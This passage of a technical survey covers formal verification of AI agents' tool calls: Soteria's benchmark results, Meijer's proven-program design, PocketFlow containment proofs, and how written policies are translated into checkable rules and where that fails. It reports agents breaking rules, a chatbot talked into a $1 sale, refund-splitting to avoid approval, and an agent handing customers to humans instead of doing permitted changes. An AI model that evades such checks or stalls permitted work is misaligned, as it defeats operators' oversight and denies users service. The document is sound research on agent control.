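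Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark. The alternatives followed the rules on 41.9% to 93.0% of tasks. In the next table, a success is a task completed without a violation, and the last column compares the cost per task without enforcement and with Soteria.

| Benchmark and model | Completed, no enforcement | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
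| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 / $0.125 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | $0.020 / $0.134 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | $0.076 / $0.132 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 / $0.796 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 / $0.154 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 38.6% | 45.6% | $0.031 / $0.132 |
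| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | $0.074 / $0.195 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 / $0.640 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 / $0.033 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% | $0.212 / $0.037 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | $0.341 / $0.083 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 / $0.431 |

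Averaged over the twelve rows, Soteria succeeded on 46.9% of tasks and the best alternative on 27.5%. The largest gain was for Opus on retail tasks, and it came mostly from having a plan rather than from blocking. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with all of them when it had a plan that named the next step.

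On the two customer service benchmarks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as no enforcement, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, one plan is enough for a task, and Soteria was cheaper than no enforcement with every model.

The Toolathlon results also include the main exception to the claim that safety and completion need not conflict. Haiku completed 7 of the 43 tasks without enforcement and 4 with Soteria, while Opus completed 13 without enforcement and 8 with Soteria. Soteria still has the higher success rate because most of the completions without enforcement broke a rule. Depending on the rule, those completions may still be useful. In many of the violations on this benchmark, the agent didn't list a directory before writing a file or didn't read the file afterwards, and a file written without those steps may be fine.

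Most of these figures come from a single run. For GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, He and colleagues repeated the test five times, with three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Conformance differed more clearly, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

### How much of the effect comes from the proof

He and colleagues also built the system up one component at a time and tested each version on the airline tasks:

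| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With proof | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With proof and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With proof, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Each model committed only three fewer violations when its plans were proved. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once sub-plans were available, so most of its remaining violations probably occurred because the model departed from a correct plan, which a proof alone does not prevent.

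The monitor removed every remaining violation and produced the largest rise in success. But these tests add the monitor last and never pair it with an unproven plan, so nobody has measured what the proof contributes once the monitor is in place. The contribution could be large for tasks like the rebooking at the start of this section, where the monitor's refusal comes too late to help.

### What 100% conformance means

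Soteria's monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so a monitor that works correctly will score 100% on any rule it can enforce by refusing a call. Soteria's perfect score therefore confirms that the implementation works, but it doesn't show that the rules capture the airline's policy.

While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some rules they had encoded wrongly and added others that were missing. Any company would want to do this before relying on such rules, but it shows that the first versions contained errors even after people had reviewed them.

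The published list still has gaps. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount, and a separate rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. A payment of $200 to two passengers on a delayed flight would therefore conform, although they should receive $100 in total. Another rule requires every SQL command that deletes rows to contain the word WHERE, but a command whose WHERE condition is true for every row would satisfy this rule and still delete every row.

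Other requirements can't be checked from a trace of tool calls. Sah and colleagues counted an irreversible change made by an agent without the customer's explicit confirmation as a violation. None of Soteria's airline and retail rules covers confirmation, because it happens in the conversation. The trace also covers only one task, so a rule that checks it could not enforce the shop's daily limit on refunds.

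An agent can also violate a rule without causing harm. The flown-flight rule requires a call to a particular tool, so an agent that instead read the dates in the reservation and correctly concluded that no flight had departed would still violate it. Part of the gap between Soteria and the alternatives may therefore reflect how closely each followed the encoded procedure rather than how much harm it prevented.

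The contracts matter as much as the rules, because the proof assumes that each tool behaves as its contract specifies. A contract for Railway's volumeDelete that omitted the loss of the backups would have allowed a valid proof of a plan that destroyed them. The monitor compares each result with the postcondition and aborts the task if they disagree, but only after the call has taken effect. It would also miss any side effect that the contract omits.

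Another weakness is that the rule requires an earlier check that no flight has departed but sets no limit on how old that check can be. If the customer takes an hour to agree to cancel, the plane may have left by then. A cancellation tool that repeated the check as it made the change, like a commit guard, would fix this.

Soteria accepts only plans without cycles, so a plan can't retry a call until the service answers. A plan can apply an operation to each item in a list. It can also leave a judgement to the language model, such as which flights suit the customer, if it includes a condition that the answer must meet. The proof assumes that the answer meets this condition, and Soteria checks the actual answer at run time.

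### Meijer's proposal: run the proven program itself

Erik Meijer, who worked on the programming languages Visual Basic and C#, wants to remove the step in which an agent can stray from its plan. He argued for formally verifying agents' workflows in *Guardians of the Agents* and set out a design in a conference talk, *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026). The agent writes a complete program instead of issuing tool calls one by one. A separate verifier checks the program against the company's rules, and the program runs only if it passes.

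His first example is the chatbot of a car dealer that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. Suppose the floor price for that model is $40,000. The business rules define a set of permitted deals, each with a customer, a model and a price p, where p must be at least the floor price. The agent's program also defines a set of deals. The program is safe if its set lies entirely within the permitted one, so an SMT solver looks for a deal in the first set that isn't in the second:

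p = 1 ∧ p < 40,000

The formula is true, so the $1 sale is a counterexample and the verifier rejects the program. The same method can search for a path by which private data reaches the internet.

Meijer argues that agents should be treated as guilty until proven innocent. He thinks refusing a safe program does little harm, because the agent can now easily write another and because nothing has run yet that would need undoing. The Soteria results support the second reason better than the first, since repeated planning multiplied the cost of customer service tasks.

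In the talk, he also divides the work as proof-carrying code does, with the model as the untrusted producer of the proof. For this he prefers a restricted logic whose rules read almost like English and which a solver can handle automatically. He considers Lean, the language of Cedar's formal model, too demanding for most developers. But the summary of a later talk, in *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (Meijer, 2026), describes an architecture that includes Lean and Dafny, where agents submit plans with machine-checkable proofs.

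Running the proven program closes the gap that left Soteria with 12 and 22 violations before it added the monitor. However, the program has to anticipate every branch, as in Soteria's strict mode. The checker does reject invalid proofs, which is why Meijer calls the scheme "watertight," but the verdict also depends on the business rules, on how the tools behave, and on a model correctly translating the customer's request into logic. His talk argues for the design without presenting any tests with agents.

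### PocketFlow: a proof about the framework

Soteria and Meijer's design both need a new proof for every plan. A single proof can cover every plan if it is about the software that carries out the agent's actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses Dafny to prove properties of PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for building agents. PocketFlow's main loop runs each action the model chooses and passes control to the next step. The proof shows that this loop reads files only inside a configured workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps.

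The proof makes no assumption about the model's training or intentions. In Dafny, the model appears as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of the type Action. That type lists the kinds of action the framework accepts, with their arguments. Let s be the framework's state, a the action, e the resulting effect on the outside world and s′ the next state. If I is the invariant that the three rules have held so far, the proof has to establish:

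for every a in Action, if I(s) holds and a leads from s to s′ with effect e, then the policy permits e and I(s′) holds

If the model requests a file outside the workspace, the only available transition is one where e is "no effect". This applies the step-by-step argument for invariants from the first section to an agent.

The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the typed actions, and Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect available to the agent does. They acknowledge that the guarantee breaks down if one of those actions is a general command line, because the proof then shows only that the agent may run commands. The PocketOS agent had such an action and a token on disk. The proof also applies to a formal model of the loop. Dafny compiles verified code to Python, but the proof does not cover the compiler, the Python runtime or the code that parses the model's output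 into actions.

The three rules are also much simpler than Soteria's. They consist of request checks and a counter, and would allow a cancellation without a check on whether the flight had been flown, if both tools were on the approved list. The method allows richer rules, because a policy can refer to the recorded state as well as the action. It could in principle prove that a monitor like Soteria's refuses every call that breaks a rule over the trace, whatever the model proposes. Moon and Varshney expect the work to grow with the number of action types, and PocketFlow's interface has only four.

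Language models wrote the specification and the proof. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that formulates the property, to stop the models from merely restating what the code does. They also required deliberately damaged versions of the proof to fail. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the framework.

For comparison, the process was repeated with the code visible. One of the two test programs retrieved documents, but the template for the safety property had no field for document retrieval. The model left the nearest field empty, so the property applied to every entry in a list that was always empty. That made it true automatically, just as "every team has a player" is true of a database without teams. Dafny accepted the proof, and the damaged versions failed as they should. Nothing in the process revealed that the property no longer restricted what the program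 could do.

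## From written policy to formal rules: how often the translation is right

Every check described so far compares a change with rules in a formal language, but companies write their policies in ordinary prose. People or, increasingly, language models have to translate that prose into rules. If the translation is wrong, even a checker that works perfectly can allow changes the company meant to forbid.

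### One sentence, three rules

Take the policy "refunds over 200 dollars need a manager's approval". It leaves open whether the limit applies to each refund or to everything a customer gets back in a day, and whether the 200 dollars include sales tax. For a refund r, write n(r) for the amount before tax and t(r) for the tax. Three possible rules are:

- **Per refund, before tax:** if n(r) > 200, a manager must have approved r.
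- **Per refund, with tax:** if n(r) + t(r) > 200, a manager must have approved r.
- **Per customer, before tax:** if the day's refunds to that customer, including r, add up to more than 200 before tax, a manager must have approved r.

With a tax of 10%, the rules disagree on ordinary cases:

| Case | Per refund, before tax | Per refund, with tax | Per customer, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of 190, plus 19 tax | no approval | approval | no approval |
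| Two refunds of 120 to one customer, plus 12 tax each | no approval | no approval | approval for the second |
| One refund of 250, plus 25 tax | approval | approval | approval |

A sound checker that applies the rule to each refund's pre-tax amount can still allow two refunds of 120. If the company meant a limit per customer, an agent can avoid approval by splitting a refund of 240 in half.

An SMT solver can find such cases. Given n ≤ 200 and n + t > 200, it returns values such as n = 190 and t = 19. But it can only compare readings that somebody has written down, and it can't determine which one the company meant. The rule language may also influence which reading a model chooses. A model that drafts the rule in Cedar can express both per-refund versions directly, but not the per-customer one, because Cedar evaluates one request at a time.

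### From a draft to an approved rule

Systems that translate policies mostly follow the same sequence. A language model drafts the rules. A parser and a type checker reject malformed ones, and a solver looks for contradictions and for rules that never apply. Software then generates example cases, and a person who knows the policy judges them and approves or corrects the rules. Each step finds different errors:

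| Step | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and type checker | a missing bracket, an unknown field, a number compared with text | a limit of 200 applied to an amount in cents |
| Solver | rules that contradict each other, a rule that can never apply | a wrong limit, a rule that nobody wrote |
| Generated cases | errors that change the verdict on a case the person sees | errors that change only other cases |
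| Approval | wrong readings and missing rules that the person notices | whatever the person overlooks |

A rule can pass a syntax check and still mistranslate the policy. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes ARPaCCino, a system that writes Rego rules for Terraform plans. OPA's own command for checking rules covers only syntax, so a human expert accepts or rejects each rule. In the paper's example, the user asks the system to allow only virtual machines with 4 cores. The resulting rule rejects any machine in the plan's main module that specifies a core count other than 4. However, it passes a machine whose configuration has no core count, because in Rego a condition on a missing field is never met. It also skips machines in nested modules, which Terraform lists separately.

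The machine in the example had 4 cores and passed. A rule that never rejected anything would also have passed it, so a test needs at least one machine that the rule should reject. The full experiment used five policies on one Terraform configuration, and three of them required changes to it. Five policies are too few to estimate an error rate. Errors in the rules matter more here than usual because ARPaCCino edits the configuration until it satisfies the generated rule, so a wrong rule will lead it to change correct infrastructure.

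Software that generates test cases from a formal rule can vary only the quantities the rule contains. If the drafted refund rule has no variable for tax, no generated case will mention tax, and the person will not be prompted to consider it. Tests from another source can help. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow for checking programs in any language that tests a drafted specification against cases taken from the software's existing materials or written by agents. The user can also review the results. The paper cautions that this workflow is not end-to-end verification, because not all of the translations are formally confirmed.

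People also find formal rules hard to review. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked participants to review changes to access policies. Accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39% to 93% when participants had a readable description of the requests that a policy allowed. The researchers' tool first derives an exact description from the policy, then has a language model simplify it. If the simplified version departs too far from the exact one, the tool shows the exact one. Without this check, a fluent but wrong summary could lead a reviewer to approve a bad rule.

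### What the accuracy figures measure

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying agents. Their main evidence comes from one benchmark, in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. The lower figure is for OpenAI's GPT-4o without special training, and the survey gives the higher one for the best model that researchers had trained on the task.

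*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) bases that benchmark on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file gives the starting state and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

In the benchmark, a model has to write a problem file from an English description. There are 145,918 problem files with matching descriptions, covering three simple domains: stacking blocks, moving balls with a gripper, and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others are abstract, such as a request for a tower of a certain height.

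Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing the text of two files isn't enough to grade the result. Zuo and colleagues instead turn each file into a graph of objects and facts. They add any missing facts that must be true whenever the goal is met. Then they look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical. They prove that this test accepts a file exactly when it describes the intended problem.

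Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. For roughly seven in ten files, a planner would have produced a working plan for the wrong problem. For example, if the description specifies a tower of three blocks but the file specifies a tower of two, the planner solves the two-block problem without reporting an error.

The Planetarium result is strong evidence that a file can pass syntax checks and still have the wrong meaning, but weaker evidence about business rules. Dantas and colleagues use it to warn about models with incorrect preconditions and effects, but the benchmark supplies the domain file that contains those. GPT-4o's mistakes were in the starting states and goals, which often involved dozens of facts.

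Newer models did much better on a related task. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. They had refined the prompt over several rounds, and the models translated only goals, so the rise from 24.8% can't be credited to newer models alone. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the game's formal model couldn't represent.

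Even if each rule has a 96% chance of being translated correctly, a large policy will probably contain an error. Soteria's largest rule set, which took people hours to correct, had 41 rules. If errors were independent, the chance that all 41 were right would be 0.96⁴¹, or about 19%.

Ambiguous sentences also affect how researchers measure accuracy. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into a logic for the order of events. Several language models each propose a formula, and the system uses differences in meaning between the formulas to guide them towards one answer. It scored 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets, but only after the researchers had removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where each sentence needs one correct answer, but a company can't discard half its policy. On driving law, the main obstacle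 was the lack of formal terms for what the law describes.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), that translates a written policy into formal rules and checks a chatbot's answers about the policy against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARc, and the results below are from a later version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues. ARc does not check an agent's tool calls, but it translates the policy in the same way.

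The service first splits the policy document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules, and the service merges the results. People can then inspect the rules in a fixed "if … then" form of English, which the service produces from templates so that a model can't add anything to it. They can also write test questions or have a solver generate cases.

To check an answer, three language models each translate the question and answer into a claim of the form "if these facts hold, this follows". A solver compares the three translations. By default, ARc approves an answer only if all three agree and the claim follows from the policy.

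The paper's example is a park that charges 37.50 dollars in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of value, but doing so caps their discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A chatbot tells a senior with 35.40 dollars that this isn't enough. ARc finds a counterexample in which the senior uses 15 credits and spends 32.125 dollars before tax, or about 35.34 with tax. Two of Anthropic's models had wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

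But ARc's verdict depends on what "final expense" means. The formal rule applies the tax only to what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the whole admission fee, including the part paid with credits, the cheapest ticket would cost 35.75 dollars and the chatbot would be right. The solver's arithmetic is correct under either reading.

An and colleagues report a soundness above 99%, but they define the word differently from its usual meaning for a checker:

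soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

In a test on policy documents, ARc checked 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, making 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them, for a soundness of 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). In the 1,131 decisions where the answer was valid, it approved only 169 (14.9%). Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved everything would score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were valid. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its score by declining to answer, and they report the 14.9% alongside it. They chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to be wrongly approved.

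Requiring agreement reduced the errors at a high price in valid answers:

| Method | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 |
| ARc, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 |

The language models that judged answers without formal logic wrongly approved three times as many answers as ARc did with three translations, but they also approved more than twice as many valid ones. Their approvals were almost as reliable as ARc's, with 7.6% wrong compared with 5.6%.

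Nobody had corrected the formal policies in that test. In a separate study, people spent several hours correcting the formal version of Ryanair's refund policy. The study used 62 test statements. After the corrections, ARc approved 45.5% of the valid ones, up from 25.0%, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only 18 of the statements were not valid, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. About two thirds of the tests had also been available during the corrections.

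The corrections show that a solver can miss a conflict between rules. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who weren't on a flight that operated, but a later section grants refunds to those who were denied boarding. The first draft included both rules without making the second an exception to the first. Both can hold as long as nobody is ever denied boarding, so the problem appeared only when a test question described such a passenger and ARc reported the situation as impossible.

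A person also had to decide whether the policy's refund for delays of at least five hours applied to passengers who took the delayed flight, because the wording was unclear.

ARc is conservative partly because it translates each answer, which also takes 5 to 15 seconds. A tool call already has named fields, so a checker for agents can often skip this step and translate only the policy.

### When a model writes both the rule and its specification

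VeriGuard, from Google, adds a proof to the process. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model turn a safety request into a Python function that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The model also writes constraints, which are formal conditions on the function's inputs and results. The system then refines both in three stages:

1. It looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading and records it as an assumption.
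2. A model writes tests, and the system revises the function until they pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.
3. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints.

In the first stage, the model could ask the user whether the refund limit includes tax. Asking is more useful than any later proof, because the answer comes from someone who knows. Without a user to ask, the model might assume that the limit applies to each refund before tax, and write both the function and the constraints to fit that assumption. Nagini would then prove that the function meets the constraints, even though the function would still allow the two refunds of 120.

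VeriGuard's proof can find a function that mishandles an unusual input. It is weaker evidence that the constraints match the policy's meaning, because the function and the constraints come from the same request. When VeriGuard revises the constraints, the model also receives the previous version of the function, so it can write constraints that just describe what the code already does. Moon and Varshney hid the code at this step to prevent that. VeriGuard may also respond to a failed proof by changing the constraints instead of the function.

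Another model fills in the function's inputs when the agent runs, because the information may be in unstructured text. If that model reads the amount incorrectly, the proved function will return the wrong verdict. Miculicich and colleagues evaluate VeriGuard on resistance to attacks, completed tasks and correct access decisions. These measures don't show how often the constraints express what the user meant.

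ActGov separates the drafted rules from the properties they must satisfy. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that got through earlier. The solver Z3 then tests them against safety assertions that were fixed beforehand. For an assertion A, it searches for a situation r and a decision v such that:

r is a possible situation, the rules give decision v in r, and A does not hold for r and v

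If Z3 finds a counterexample to an assertion, the model has to revise the rules. Once no counterexamples remain, an administrator reviews the rules before deployment. This test is more independent than VeriGuard's because the assertions aren't rewritten along with the rules. Zhang and colleagues claim that the result rules out exploitable loopholes, but Z3 can find only loopholes that violate one of the assertions.

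ActGov also replaces detailed data with a short list of labels, such as whether an argument came from the user or an untrusted source. This makes the search finite, but it can move an ambiguity from the rules to the step that sets the labels. A refund rule might become "if over_limit, then approved", which is correct under all three readings because the choice between them would depend on how the label is set. ActGov computes some labels with ordinary code and others with a language model. If the model labels an attacker's account number as coming from the user, the verified rules may allow the payment.

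### Rules for each request

Soteria's rules cover a whole domain, such as airline bookings, and stay the same from task to task. RefineAct instead writes a new specification for every request. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026) argue in *RefineAct* that rules written in advance don't adapt to new tasks. A general airline policy can't contain an instruction such as "don't change anything without asking me".

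RefineAct turns the request into a goal and a plan in Prolog, a language for logical rules. Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, and the agent may take a step only if earlier steps have established its precondition. RefineAct also checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns and blocks any that match or refers them to the user.

Batole and colleagues' own example shows how a condition can get lost. The user asks to transfer 500 dollars to Alice if the balance exceeds 1,000. The formal goal includes the threshold of 1,000 and a label for a balance check. The plan has two steps:

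1. Check the balance, which establishes that the balance is known.
2. Transfer 500 dollars, which requires that the balance is known and that the user confirms the details.

Neither step requires the balance to exceed 1,000. With a balance of 600, the logical check would allow the transfer, and only the user's confirmation could stop it. RefineAct checks the translation's syntax, and this plan would pass because it is valid Prolog.

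The system still helped in tests. On 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which agents use emulated tools, the share with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%. The score for completing the task rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. A language model graded the results, and the study didn't measure how many specifications matched the requests. The failure rate stayed highest for finance (47%) and smart-home devices (48%). For finance, Batole and colleagues suggest that the translation missed some preconditions in tasks with several authorization steps. RefineAct also isn't sound, because after three failed revisions it can let the agent's last proposal run.

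A company can review fixed rules once and use them for thousands of tasks. Rules for a single request need a new translation each time, and reviewing it could take the user longer than doing the task. RefineAct referred 21.4% of the proposed actions to the user. Reviewing an action is less work for the user than reading Prolog, but it tests one action at a time.

The two kinds of rule work well together if an action has to satisfy both. A mistake in the request's rules can then block a permitted action or allow something the user didn't want, but it can't override the company's limits. ActGov, for example, derives which tools a task may use from the user's request and also applies its general security rules.

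### Why two checkers can agree and both be wrong

Comparing two checkers built from the same specification tests whether each program follows the specification, but not whether the specification matches what the company intended. Suppose the specification applies the per-refund limit before tax, but the company meant the limit to include tax. The checkers could agree on a million random refunds, and both would still allow a refund of 190 plus 19 tax.

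*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measures how messages between agents affect policy violations, so its verdicts have to be reliable. A second, separately written evaluator agreed with the main one in all 1,200 cases, and the checks rejected all 2,000 records that Zhu had deliberately altered. Zhu concludes only that the implementation is consistent with the specifications, since no person had confirmed that the specifications had the intended meaning.

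Independent translations of the original prose provide better evidence. If one sets a limit per refund and another sets a limit per customer, the disagreement shows that the prose is ambiguous. ARc uses three models for this reason. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models with similar training may all produce the same wrong translation.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a way to check a translation without a reference answer. A model formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into English and formalizes the new sentence. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system identifies the step that caused the difference and tries to repair it. The researchers applied the method to Texas traffic and wildlife law.

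A round trip would probably catch a lost threshold like the one in RefineAct's example if only one of the translations dropped it. It can't identify an unintended reading of the policy. If the first formula limits each refund before tax, an accurate English version will describe that limit, and formalizing it again will give an equivalent formula.

A wrong translation can also give the right verdict on every case anyone tries. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses proofs in Lean to control tool calls, cites research on detecting such translations. It limits its guarantee to a human-reviewed policy and trusted inputs.

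The most direct way to test whether a formal rule matches the written policy is to have people who know the policy decide a set of cases before they see the rule. The cases should include difficult ones, such as amounts near the limit, repeated refunds and exceptions from other sections. Amazon's airline study did this on a small scale, with some questions from three people and hand-assigned labels. If the experts disagree on a case, the company has to settle the policy before anyone can translate it correctly.

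## Which invariants cannot be checked before commit, and what makes checks expensive

Even a correctly translated rule may be impossible to enforce before commit, or may take too long to check. Some of these limits follow from theorems, so better engineering will not remove them. Others come from the time or resources a check takes, which a different design can often reduce.

### Rules that say "eventually"

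Agents that leave temporary resources running increase cloud bills, so an operator might want the rule "every temporary resource is eventually removed". A program that can only watch the agent and stop it cannot enforce this rule, because it is not a safety property. Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor of this kind sees each step just before it happens. It knows the past but not the future. Write p(σ) for its test of whether an execution σ is acceptable. The test must meet three conditions:

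1. It judges one execution at a time, because the monitor sees only the current one.
2. If it rejects the steps so far, it rejects every continuation of them. The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. If it rejects an infinite execution, it does so after a finite number of steps. A monitor that waits forever never acts.

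A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. The clean-up rule does not meet them. Suppose an agent creates a test database, keeps working and never deletes it. The rule forbids this execution, so by the third condition the monitor must reject it at some point, say after step 500. By the second condition, it must then reject every continuation, including one in which the agent deletes the database at step 501. But that continuation obeys the rule. The same contradiction arises whatever the step, so no such monitor exists.

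Schneider found that letting the agent try another step after the monitor refuses one, instead of halting the agent, doesn't enlarge the set of rules the monitor can enforce.

A monitor can enforce a deadline in steps but not one in hours, such as the 24-hour deadline for restoring a database, because it can't stop time from passing. If the agent must delete the database within 100 tool calls, the monitor can refuse the hundredth call unless it is the deletion. The operator gains little from this, since an agent that doesn't make the deletion is stuck and the database still costs money.

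The theorem covers only monitors that watch execution and stop it. A cloud platform can also act, for example by deleting expired resources. The checker then enforces an ordinary condition on the state, "every temporary resource has an expiry time", and a scheduled program deletes the resources once they expire. They are deleted only if that program keeps running. Proofs about a complete action plan also fall outside the theorem, so Soteria can require a later step.

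### Rules that compare several runs

"The report reveals nothing about salaries" is a different kind of problem. Suppose an agent writes a monthly report for all staff and can read the salary table. The report includes one sentence about the budget, and two versions of the agent choose it differently:

| | Salaries total 4.8 million | Salaries total 5.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | "on track" | "on track" |
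| Version B | "on track" | "under review" |

In a month when salaries total 4.8 million, both versions write "on track". Version A reveals nothing, while anyone who knows how version B works learns that the total is below some threshold. If both read the same tables in the same order, a monitor sees two identical runs and has to give them the same verdict. The rule is about what the report would have said if the salaries had been different:

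for all runs r and r′ that differ only in the salaries, report(r) = report(r′)

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named such rules hyperproperties. An ordinary rule allows or forbids each run on its own, while a hyperproperty allows or forbids a whole system, represented by the set of all its possible runs. Secrecy is the best-known example. Another is "the mean response time over all runs is under one second", because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

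*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) points out that the standard logics for the order of events refer to one run at a time, and proposes two logics whose formulas can refer to several runs at once. These can express the salary rule precisely, but a monitor that sees only one run still lacks the information to determine whether the rule holds.

Refusals can cause a leak. Blocking some runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for which it chooses. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. If only the runs that output the secret bit are allowed, every output reveals the secret. Similarly, an agent that has never seen the salaries and picks a sentence about the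 budget at random reveals nothing about them. If a fact-checker blocks every incorrect sentence, any sentence that gets through reveals something about them.

Operators can enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as "an agent that has read the salary table may not write to the report". This prevents the leak through the report but also blocks the harmless version A. Giving the agent a copy of the database without salaries is simpler, as long as the agent can't get the salaries elsewhere.

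### Why no algorithm can verify every program

Agents write scripts as well as single tool calls. An operator might want a tool that reads any script and determines whether it preserves an invariant such as b ≥ 0. Suppose such a tool exists, always finishes and is always right. Call it Judge, and consider this script, D:

```
if Judge(text of D) == "preserves the invariant":
    set the balance to -1
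else:
    do nothing
```

If Judge reports that D preserves the invariant, D breaks it. If Judge reports that D breaks the invariant, D leaves the balance alone. Judge is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The argument is a variant of the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program finishes.

No real script looks like D, but the problem also affects plain SQL without loops. *On the automated verification of web applications with embedded SQL* (Itzhaky, Kotek and colleagues, 2016) explains that core SQL is as expressive as first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". Therefore, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an SQL command guarantees a given condition.

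A one-line deletion is enough to show why. Suppose a company allows its tables to satisfy some complicated condition φ only during maintenance, which it marks with a row in a separate table. The invariant is:

the maintenance row exists, or φ is false

Suppose an invariant requires a maintenance row to be present whenever the other tables satisfy a first-order formula φ, and a transaction deletes that row. If any possible database satisfies φ, the transaction could start from that database with the row present and break the invariant. The transaction preserves the invariant only if no database of any size satisfies φ, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide this for every φ.

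These results rule out a tool that handles every case. A tool can still handle many cases and return no answer for the others, or its designers can exclude the difficult ones.

### Three ways round the problem

The first option is to restrict the rules, as Cedar's designers did. Itzhaky and colleagues did the same with a logic in which at most two variables may range over unlimited data and the others range over fixed lists. This logic can express "nobody subscribes to the same newsletter twice" but not "a newsletter has at most two administrators", which requires comparing three people. Their version of SQL also tests only whether values are equal, so it can't express a minimum balance.

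In exchange, their tool can in principle always reach an answer. They used it on part of PANDA, a web tool for managing newsletters. When a user asks to subscribe or unsubscribe, PANDA emails a link with a code, and the same function confirms both kinds of request. Suppose a user asks to subscribe, then asks to unsubscribe before confirming. The second code replaces the first. When the user clicks the second link, they aren't yet a subscriber, so the function treats the request as one to subscribe and subscribes them.

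The researchers translated the PHP by hand and chose how many codes the analysis would consider. Three codes were enough to expose the error. The analysis also assumes that the database engine works correctly.

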